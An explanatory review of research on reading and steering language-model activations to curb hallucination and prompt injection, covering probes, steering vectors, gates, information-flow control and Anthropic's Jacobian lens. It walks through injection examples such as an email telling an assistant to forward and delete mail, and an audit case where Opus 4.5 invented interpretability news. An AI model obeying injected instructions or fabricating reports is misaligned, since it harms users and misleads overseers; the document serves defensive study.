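# Using a language model's internal representations to control hallucination and prompt injection

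## Background: the two failures and what can be read inside a model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two of its best-known failures are hallucination, in which it confidently states something that is false or that the supplied source does not support, and prompt injection, in which it treats text from an outsider as an instruction. Researchers have found that the numbers a model computes while producing its output contain patterns tied to each failure. Some propose changing those patterns, halting the output when they appear, or training on them.

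Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, year and university, but every title and year was wrong. Lawyers have also filed such inventions in court. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had violated professional conduct rules after AI-invented legal authorities appeared in a brief, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

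*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) illustrates the attack with an assistant that reads and summarises its owner's email. Someone emails the owner a message telling the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address and then delete them. By default, nothing stops the assistant from obeying. This was a thought experiment about a prototype, and *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) reported no significant use of the technique by attackers as late as November 2025. That has started to change. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

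### What counts as each failure

"Hallucination" covers both false statements and statements that the source text does not support. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question that asks who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but factually wrong, while the newer name may be correct but the passage does not support it. A method that pushes a model towards its source can therefore reduce unsupported statements and increase false ones on the same question, so researchers have to report which error they counted.

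Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only by memorising them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a model fresh from pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text) will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that declines.

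If training rewards guessing, a model's activations may carry signs of uncertainty that its wording doesn't show, and internal methods could use them. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signs. But editing activations is unlikely to supply a fact the model never stored, such as a person's birthday, so the best available result in that case is for the model to decline to answer or run a search.

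Prompt injection also comes in two kinds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls an injection direct when the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions, and indirect when the instruction sits in third-party data that the model retrieves. The forwarded-mail case is indirect, as is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form, which matters most here because the attacker and the victim are different people.

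Three aspects of an injection are easy to confuse: whether the instruction is in the input (presence), whether the model's activations register it as an instruction (recognition), and whether the model carries it out (compliance). An assistant asked to summarise a suspicious email should recognise the instruction, and perhaps mention it, without complying. A detector that responds only to presence would flag every security newsletter that quotes an attack.

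### Why injection is possible at all

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes the response of an application built on a language model as $f(p)$, where $f$ is the model and $p$ is the prompt. The prompt joins an instruction, such as "summarise this email", and the data to process, such as the email itself, into one sequence.

Older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts what follows the text so far, with no separate categories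 for data and instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that developers should limit what a hijacked model can do.

In modern chat models, developers mark the parts of a prompt with role tags, special markers that label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or another source. Training teaches the model to give system text more authority than user text and to treat tool output as information only. But the tags are still part of the input sequence, so whether they work depends on how the model has learned to process them internally.

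### The machinery

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. In two models in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, activations are 2,048 and 2,816 numbers long.

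Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ adds its attention output. The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that one layer writes can persist and influence many later layers. This also makes the stream convenient to read and edit.

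Attention moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values and writes the result into the current position's stream. This is how a sentence in a retrieved email can affect a word the model writes several hundred tokens later.

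A model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input, usually many tokens in parallel. During decoding, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token passes through all the layers in turn. The software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them instead of recomputing them.

An edit that starts only at decoding leaves a malicious email's cached keys and values unchanged, so every new token can still attend to them. An edit during prefill changes what goes into the cache. A check at the end of prefill can act before the model writes anything.

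### Directions, probes and a score for detectors

Much of the work on model internals relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a property such as "this text is a command" corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the vector $\phi$ represents that direction, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the property is present in activation $h$. For example, with $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the dot product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. When one direction is not enough, researchers use a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of several directions.

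Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They point to properties that models encode nonlinearly, and caution that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model represents refusal only along that direction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. (Not all tools are classifiers. The Jacobian lens, for example, lists the words an activation disposes the model to produce.) The main danger with a probe is that it learns some other feature that happens to accompany the property. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wanted a probe for which role, such as user, the model treats a passage as coming from. In ordinary conversations, text in user tags also sounds like a user, so a probe could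 learn the style instead of the tags. They therefore took passages of web text, wrapped each passage in five different role tags in turn, and trained the probe to tell the tags apart.

Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. For the model's reasoning passages, the probe assigned the "own reasoning" role an average probability of 85% with correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. One conversation is weak evidence, but they found that style outweighed tags in other models too. If they are right, role tags fail as a barrier because text that sounds like a trusted role produces similar activations to text that has the tag.

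Studies usually grade a probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three emails with injections the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives four clean emails 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The injected email at 0.9 scores higher than all four clean ones, the one at 0.7 higher than three, and the one at 0.4 higher than two. The injected email therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. In an exploratory test of a role-based injection signal on two models, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports values from 0.631 to 0.822, which are better than chance but well below what an unattended safeguard would need.

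AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the failure is. If one email in a thousand carries an injection, then 10,000 emails contain ten injections. A detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of clean emails would catch nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

### Three forms of control, four claims

Steering, the most direct form of control, changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output, for instance by adding a direction to the residual stream or removing one from it. The dose is the strength of that change. This is an active area of research. Of the 116 works in Huang's review, 48 act on internal states and 29 of those date from 2026, although Huang notes that the count reflects the review's emphasis on steering.

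A gate is a rule that triggers an action when an internal score passes a threshold, without changing the activations. The action might be withholding an answer, sending the question to a search engine or blocking a tool call (the step in which an assistant sends an email or moves money). Developers can also check tool calls without reading any activations. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a separate guard model before tool execution. An internal gate should be judged against such external checks.

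The remaining form uses the internal pattern during training, either as a target for the activations or as part of the reward, so the finished model needs no extra components when it runs. The risk is that training lowers the probe's reading without fixing the behaviour, because the model can encode the same information somewhere the probe does not read.

Any proposal of this kind must first show that a probe can detect the property itself in new material, not merely a topic or writing style that goes with it. It must then show that changing the representation changes behaviour, since a probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. Huang treats a successful readout as a weaker claim than a successful intervention.

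The change must also reduce the failure, not just alter the output. A steered model may hallucinate about different things, or replace false statements with unsupported ones. Barez and colleagues note that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control, and that an edit that works in one model may not transfer to another. A defence against injection must meet a higher standard, because the attacker can respond to it. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so a serious test needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and adjusts to it.

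Finally, any loss of usefulness must be acceptable. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, and an assistant that ignores all incoming mail is immune to injected email. For hallucination, the main loss is in coverage, the share of questions the system still answers. For injection, it is in benign utility, how well the assistant does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking it.

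A gate can skip the causal step in this sequence because the pattern only has to appear in time and reliably enough to act on, whether or not it causes the failure. The gate's usefulness then depends almost entirely on the quality of the readout, including under attack, and on how much harm false alarms do.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of two test beds that come up repeatedly in this research, consists of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. It therefore tests whether a model repeats myths more than whether it invents citations. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, because "No comment" counts as truthful. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers 58% of the time but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time.

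AgentDojo tests an assistant on 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking). Its first version paired these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900. After each run, code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to compute two measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present, and the attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved.

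## Theory: how changing a representation could change an answer

Every later layer reads the residual stream, so editing it will probably change the output in some way. But researchers still have to find out which edit to make, and whether any edit would replace an invented answer with "I don't know".

### Finding a direction and editing along it

The usual way to find a direction starts with two sets of examples, $D^+$ with the property and $D^-$ without it. A researcher runs both through the model, records the activation $h(x)$ at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

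$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common should roughly cancel. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses 256 pairs of examples and divides $v$ by its length to get a unit vector $s$. Another option is to train a linear probe and take the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary.

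The weakness of this method is that $v$ can also capture other differences between the sets. If the invented answers happen to be longer than the true ones, $v$ will partly encode length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that this kind of contamination can occur even when the model represents the concept linearly. The choice of token also matters. In *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), Vogels, Wong and colleagues note that some researchers attach different answers to the same prompt and record the activation at the answer token, where activations may differ from those at prompt tokens. Vogels and colleagues instead sort prompts by how the model naturally behaves.

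The simplest edit adds the vector to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With a fixed $\alpha$, every activation moves by the same amount in the same direction. Vogels and colleagues argue that this is too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, where the text can become incoherent. They instead compute $\alpha$ separately for each activation, using where possible the largest value that keeps the edited activation inside a region covering 95% of the activations that accompany the target behaviour.

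To remove a property, a researcher can subtract the activation's component along $s$, which gives $h' = h - (s^\top h)s$. An activation with no component along $s$ does not change. To remove several directions, let the columns of a matrix $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted subspace, and let $P = BB^\top$. Then $Ph$ is the part of the activation inside that subspace, and subtracting it gives $h' = (I-P)h$.

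Huang separates two uses of a subspace that can look alike on paper. Writing $\delta$ for the change that the edit adds to $h$, they are

$$\delta_1 = \alpha P v, \qquad \delta_2(h) = B\,a(h)$$

In $\delta_1$ the subspace only filters a fixed vector, so every activation moves along the same line, however many dimensions the subspace has. In $\delta_2$ the coefficients $a(h)$ depend on the current activation, so the same method can push the model towards declining on one input and leave its activation unchanged on another. Removal by projection is the special case $a(h) = -B^\top h$.

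Some researchers also hold the activation's length (its norm) fixed, hoping to disturb the model less. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a two-dimensional plane and leaves every other dimension unchanged. One formula for a norm-preserving edit is

$$h' = r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;u\right)$$

where $r$ is the length of $h$, $u$ is the unit vector along the part of $h$ perpendicular to $s$, and $\gamma$, between −1 and 1, sets how closely the result points along $s$.

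If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, then the component along that direction is 3. Removing it leaves $(0, 4)$, which has length 4. Rescaling to the original length gives $(0, 5)$, the same result as the formula with $\gamma = 0$. But the rescaling also enlarges the other component from 4 to 5, an unintended 25% increase. If that component tracked how readily the model declines, a researcher who saw more refusals after the edit couldn't tell whether they came from removing the unwanted component or enlarging the other one.

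Steering towards a concept has the opposite side effect of shrinking the rest of the activation. If an activation starts with no component along $s$ and the edit sets $\gamma = 0.7$, the rest shrinks to $\sqrt{1 - 0.49}$, or about 71%, of its original size.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether steering should keep an activation's length fixed. Across seven models and four datasets, probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length stayed near chance. So the concepts they studied lie mainly in the direction, as norm-preserving methods assume. But when they steered strongly, to $\gamma = 0.7$, stretching the activation by 20% consistently gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text). They suspect that forcing a concept into a fixed length leaves less room for other information.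 This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a 20% stretch brings the rest of the activation from 71% of its original size back up to about 86%. It was also the largest stretch they tried, so the best value could be higher.

### Where and when the edit happens

If software edits the output of layer 20 at one token of an email during prefill, that token's keys and values at layers 1 to 20 stay the same because the model has already computed them. Its keys and values from layer 21 up change, and the changed versions go into the cache. Every later token that attends to that token at those layers uses the changed versions for as long as the software keeps the cache, so an edit made during a single pass over the email can influence the entire reply.

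An edit at one decoding step can change the next token and, through the current token's keys and values, influence later ones, but it can't revise what the model has already written. If the model has just named the wrong person as the author of a book, pushing it towards accuracy at that point may produce a fluent and accurate sentence about that person. To maintain its influence, a decoding method usually repeats the edit at every step, so later tokens attend to a growing number of edited ones.

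The model predicts the first word of its reply from the position of the last prompt token. An edit there can change the opening decision, such as whether to start answering at all, without changing the cached representations of the rest of the prompt. Huang notes that researchers sometimes estimate a direction in one phase (reading the prompt or generating the reply) and apply it in the other. A direction that represents the opening decision may not represent the same thing forty words into an answer.

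Editing a whole document during prefill has its own drawback, because it changes the stored information about the document before anyone knows what later questions will need. If an edit removes whatever marks part of an email as an instruction, the assistant may stop obeying the email, but it may also fail to recognize the instruction and answer "no" when the owner asks whether the email tried to give it orders.

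### What an edit could do about hallucination

Steering with a fixed vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every question, so it can produce well-placed refusals only if those activations already differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. Suppose a model declines whenever its activation measures more than 5 along some "decline" direction, and the measure is 1 for a question it can answer and 3 for one it can't. Adding 2.5 gives 3.5 and 5.5, so the model declines only the question it can't answer. Adding 4.5 gives 5.5 and 7.5, so it declines both. If both questions had started at 1, they would have stayed equal whatever amount was added, and the model would have answered both or declined both.

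An edit to a model's activations can't supply a birthday the model never stored. A fixed vector adds the same numbers for every person, so it can't encode each person's date. A state-dependent edit computes its changes from an activation that doesn't contain the date either.

A model sometimes fails to state a fact it has stored. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) recalls a case in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people work at the BBC. It replied that it didn't have the exact number, but it gave the information when questioned indirectly. Editing the model's internal representations might also draw out such facts. But an edit that makes the model more likely to answer works against one that makes it more likely to decline, so a method meant to do both has to distinguish facts the model has stored but doesn't state from those it never stored.

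Misconceptions are harder to correct. Huang notes that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently, in which case there may be no sign of ignorance to amplify.

A model's memory can conflict with a passage it is given. Huang describes work in which changing a "knowledge selection" direction changed which of the two the answer followed. This is useful when the task determines which source to use, as in summarising a document. But the direction contains no information about whether the passage is out of date, so when it might be, somebody still has to check.

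### What an edit could do about injection

This defence against prompt injection requires the model to represent retrieved text as an instruction *to follow* separately from representing it as a grammatical command. "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees" is a command, and an assistant that summarises recipes needs to keep it. An edit that weakened all imperatives would protect the assistant from injected instructions but also damage its recipe summaries. It is uncertain whether models represent the two properties separately. If Ye and colleagues are right that style outweighs role tags, an attacker has considerable influence over the representation that the defence would edit.

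Authority is a deeper problem because the same text can come from people with different authority. "Please send the signed contract to the address below" may be a legitimate request from a colleague or a request from an impostor. If the two prompts match token for token, the activations also match, apart from small numerical noise, so no edit or probe can be used to separate the two cases. The information that distinguishes them is outside the model, for example in the mail server's check on the sender or in what the owner has permitted the assistant to do.

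A developer can pass some of these outside facts to an internal method. The software that assembles the prompt can record which tokens came from the inbox, and a steering method can then edit only the representations at those tokens. This determines where to edit without reading any concept from the model's representations. It doesn't help when the owner says "do what my landlord's email asks", because the model should then follow some of the instructions in the inbox.

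### Are concepts really directions?

All the edits above assume that a direction, or at least a flat subspace, captures the property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives two decent reasons to believe this. Neural networks do much of their work with linear maps plus a constant, which handle features along straight directions with little distortion, so training may favour such features. Experiments have also reliably changed properties such as sentiment and refusal by editing along single directions. But the paper judges the strong form of this assumption, in which every feature has its own clean and universal direction, to be almost certainly false. The weaker form, in which some features are approximately linear over a useful range of doses, still holds.

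One objection is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and moving an activation along one direction also changes its reading on others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. Suppose the three directions point 120 degrees apart, with the first at $(1, 0)$ and the second at $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Moving an activation 2 units along the first direction changes its reading on the second by $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, and its reading on the third by the same amount. With thousands of dimensions, many directions can be nearly perpendicular and each side effect can be tiny, but there are many more side effects, and they grow with the size of the move.

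Another objection is that a concept's values may lie on a curve. For example, low, middle and high values might lie at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, on a half circle. A probe that reads only the first coordinate ranks all three correctly. But a straight path from low to high passes through $(0, 0)$, far from the middle value, so the activation halfway along is unlike any the model normally produces. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a concept can be linearly identifiable without being linearly traversable, and cites findings that language models represent character counts on a curve. Several 2026 methods therefore steer along a fitted curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that when the edit follows the curve, the model's output shifts smoothly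 from the starting distribution to the target one.

The representation may also change with context. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that no single vector then suits every input, so the edit has to depend on the input. Similarly, a concept may occupy a subspace rather than a single direction. For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues therefore train nonlinear predictors on the activations and extract the several directions to which the predictions are most sensitive.

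Curvature may matter less for hallucination, because getting a model to decline to answer may take only a small change that crosses a threshold, and a straight line approximates a curve well over a short distance. For prompt injection, context is probably the more serious problem, because whether a model should follow an instruction depends heavily on who sent it and what the user asked for.

### Why a direction that predicts need not cause

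Suppose both coordinates of a two-dimensional activation encode a property, but the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first coordinate can detect the property perfectly, even though adding 10 to that coordinate will not change the model's output.

More generally, let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output score changes when each number in the activation $h$ changes slightly. A probe with direction $w$ computes $w^\top h$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activation changes the output scores by roughly $\alpha J w$. Training a probe uses $h$ and the labels but not $J$, so $w^\top h$ can be highly informative even when $\alpha J w$ is close to zero.

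*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured both quantities in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. From the earliest checkpoint, probes detected the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect on the model's answers with that of random directions of the same magnitude. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better than random ones. It made the answers worse in four combinations, all early in training, and improved them in one.

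This is strong evidence that a good probe doesn't necessarily give a good steering direction, but it's weaker evidence against steering in general, because Xun edited only one layer with one simple method, on four families of artificial tasks. The near-perfect early readings are also a little suspicious. At that stage the largest model's answers were barely better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.524), so the probe may have picked up on something in the prompt's wording that the model had not learned to use. If so, the study shows that a probe can easily succeed for the wrong reason, which is also a problem for detectors.

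The gap also appears outside steering. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, probed 32 models for grammatical structure and found that the results did not predict how well the models did on tests of grammar. In work on hallucination, too, success at reading a representation has not always matched success at steering with it. Editing activations in both directions gives better evidence that a representation affects the answer. Huang describes a study that pushed activations from "true" towards "false" and back, and measured how much the model's own labelling of statements changed each time.

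### Can the data pick out one steering vector?

Even when steering works, the vector may not be the model's own representation of the concept. In the earlier model that uses only the second coordinate, adding $(1, 2)$ has the same effect on the output as adding $(-3, 2)$, although the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. A researcher could not tell from the output alone which one the model uses.

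*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically to a first approximation. Any multiple of $v_0$ also satisfies the equation, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

They tested the idea on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion, using five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. They treat changes below 0.2 as negligible. They also extracted vectors by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart but gave results within 0.2 standard deviations of each other.

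The mathematics is sound only for small doses, where the linear approximation works. $J$ also differs from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Full equivalence would need a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. The experiments have another possible explanation, since two vectors that both do very little will look equivalent. The sentiment result in particular would be less surprising if neither vector moved sentiment much.

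Non-identifiability is a limited problem for control, because someone who only wants fewer invented answers can use any vector that works. But if adding a vector makes the model more truthful, that doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of truth. Two vectors that have the same effect on the test prompts may also have different effects on other prompts, which is more worrying for injection, where an attacker chooses the prompts.

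### Mickens's objection: track the data, not the concepts

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (September 2026), the computer scientist James Mickens rejects the premise behind much of this work, at least for security. He argues that neither a model's words nor the linguistic features that researchers extract from its activations are a reliable guide to what it computes, so a defence that depends on reading those features has a weak basis. He would instead base security on tracking where data comes from and where it is allowed to go.

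Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from untrusted data inherits the untrusted label. Suppose an assistant reads an outsider's email and then tries to send a file to an address it found there. The address is labelled untrusted, so a rule outside the model can block the message or ask the owner, without checking whether the model recognised an instruction.

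Labels are difficult to use because they spread. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project at Columbia University, explains that any input token can influence any output token, so a single untrusted email can taint everything the model writes afterwards. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* likewise finds plain label-tracking too conservative for applications that mix data from many sources. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind described in *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, addresses this problem by dividing the work. One model plans the steps, a separate model without tool access handles the untrusted text, and an ordinary program enforces rules on every value passed between them.

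I find no tension, some defenders of internal methods might reply, between these rules and a look inside the model.

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* takes roughly that position, arguing that companies already surround an agent with permissions, logs and taint tracking but never look inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026) adds that someone who can find where an unsafe decision arises in a model can often fix it there without the expense of retraining. Some researchers work on both kinds of defence. Mark Russinovich, who helped develop the steering defence CounterSteer, also co-authored *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

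Layering the two approaches is attractive because they miss different attacks. A hidden line in a hotel review might cause an assistant to recommend that hotel. A rule about tool calls wouldn't stop this, because the assistant makes no forbidden call, but an internal method might weaken the line's influence. Multiplying the two failure rates overstates the protection, though. Two defences that each let through 10% of attacks together let through 1% only if their failures are independent, and an attacker will look for inputs that get past both.

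Mickens's argument is therefore strongest against using readings of a model's internal representations in place of external limits on what an assistant can do. It applies much less to hallucination, where nobody is searching for a question that defeats the method, so a signal that is right most of the time can still be useful. Data-flow rules can't replace that signal, because a birthday the model makes up would not be labeled as untrusted data.

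## Case readings: unspoken concepts seen through the Jacobian lens

A developer has to find a signal inside a model before acting on it. A probe helps only if a researcher already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples of it. The Jacobian lens needs no labels, and the words it lists can include ones the model never outputs.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper reports cases in which words such as "injection" and "fake" ranked at the top of the lens's output even though the model's reply mentioned nothing of the kind.

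### How the lens works

The lens starts from a Jacobian matrix that records how much a tiny change to an activation moves the last layer's residual stream, both at the same token and at later tokens. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes what the activation generally disposes the model to say with whatever the model happens to be doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, and over every pair of a position $t$ and a position $t'$ at or after it:

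$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_{L,t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then by $W_U$, the matrix the model itself uses to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

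"Norm" is the model's usual rescaling before its output, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The readout is the list of words with the highest probabilities. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one word (strictly, one token).

The lens averages each direction's effect across prompts, so opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens misses this direction even though the push changes the score in every prompt. The lens can detect a direction that raises the score by only 1 in every prompt, because the average is still 1.

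An older tool, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly to the activation. This works acceptably in late layers, where activations already resemble those of the final layer, but gets worse in earlier layers.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, and the word directions can usually be combined to produce any activation whatsoever. "Whatever the word directions can build" would therefore exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues get a useful category by allowing only a few directions at a time, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of points

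$$\sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $v_w$ is the direction for word $w$, $S$ is a small set of words, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. As a toy case, take three word directions in two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and allow one at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. The activation $(3, 0.1)$ lies only 0.1 from the first ray, while $(2,2)$ is a distance of 2 from the nearest one, so the lens describes the first activation well and the second badly.

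In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

### Testing whether the model uses these words

A word could appear in the readout without affecting the answer. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swap two words. They put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchange the two entries:

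$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The component perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the Jacobian lens readout at middle layers. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken middle step, swapping produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

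Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against the explanation that the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6". They also built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part, which accounts for only 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, and in just 6% when they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed. I think this is much better causal evidence than a successful probe gives.

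But some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named French as the language, and offered Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If a model follows instructions as automatically as it continues a Spanish paragraph, an injection defence that edits "injection" in the J-space could change what the model says about an email without changing whether it follows the instructions in it.

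A broader test used ablation to remove the ten most active word directions at each token, over a band of layers, sparing words the model was about to say. The heaviest version cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but left multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage almost unharmed. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model must answer trivia questions without being given options, fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), therefore goes too far when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. Broad edits to this space could easily cause more false statements than they prevent.

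### The prompt-injection case

The reading most relevant to prompt injection comes from a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model chose recent research on interpretability, the study of model internals. The agent returned fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models.

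At a position inside those results, the top words in the lens were "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", along with a Chinese character for "fake". The reply mentioned none of this. Opus 4.5 ignored the search results and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the words at the question mark included "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". (An overview figure in the same paper credits a similar readout to Sonnet 4.5.)

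This looks like recognition, but we can infer little from it about compliance. As Gurnee and colleagues describe them, the results contained false claims rather than an order, so the model had no clear instruction to obey or refuse. The user also asked for news, and the model hallucinated it. A scoring rule based only on whether the planted text had influenced the answer would still count this run as a success.

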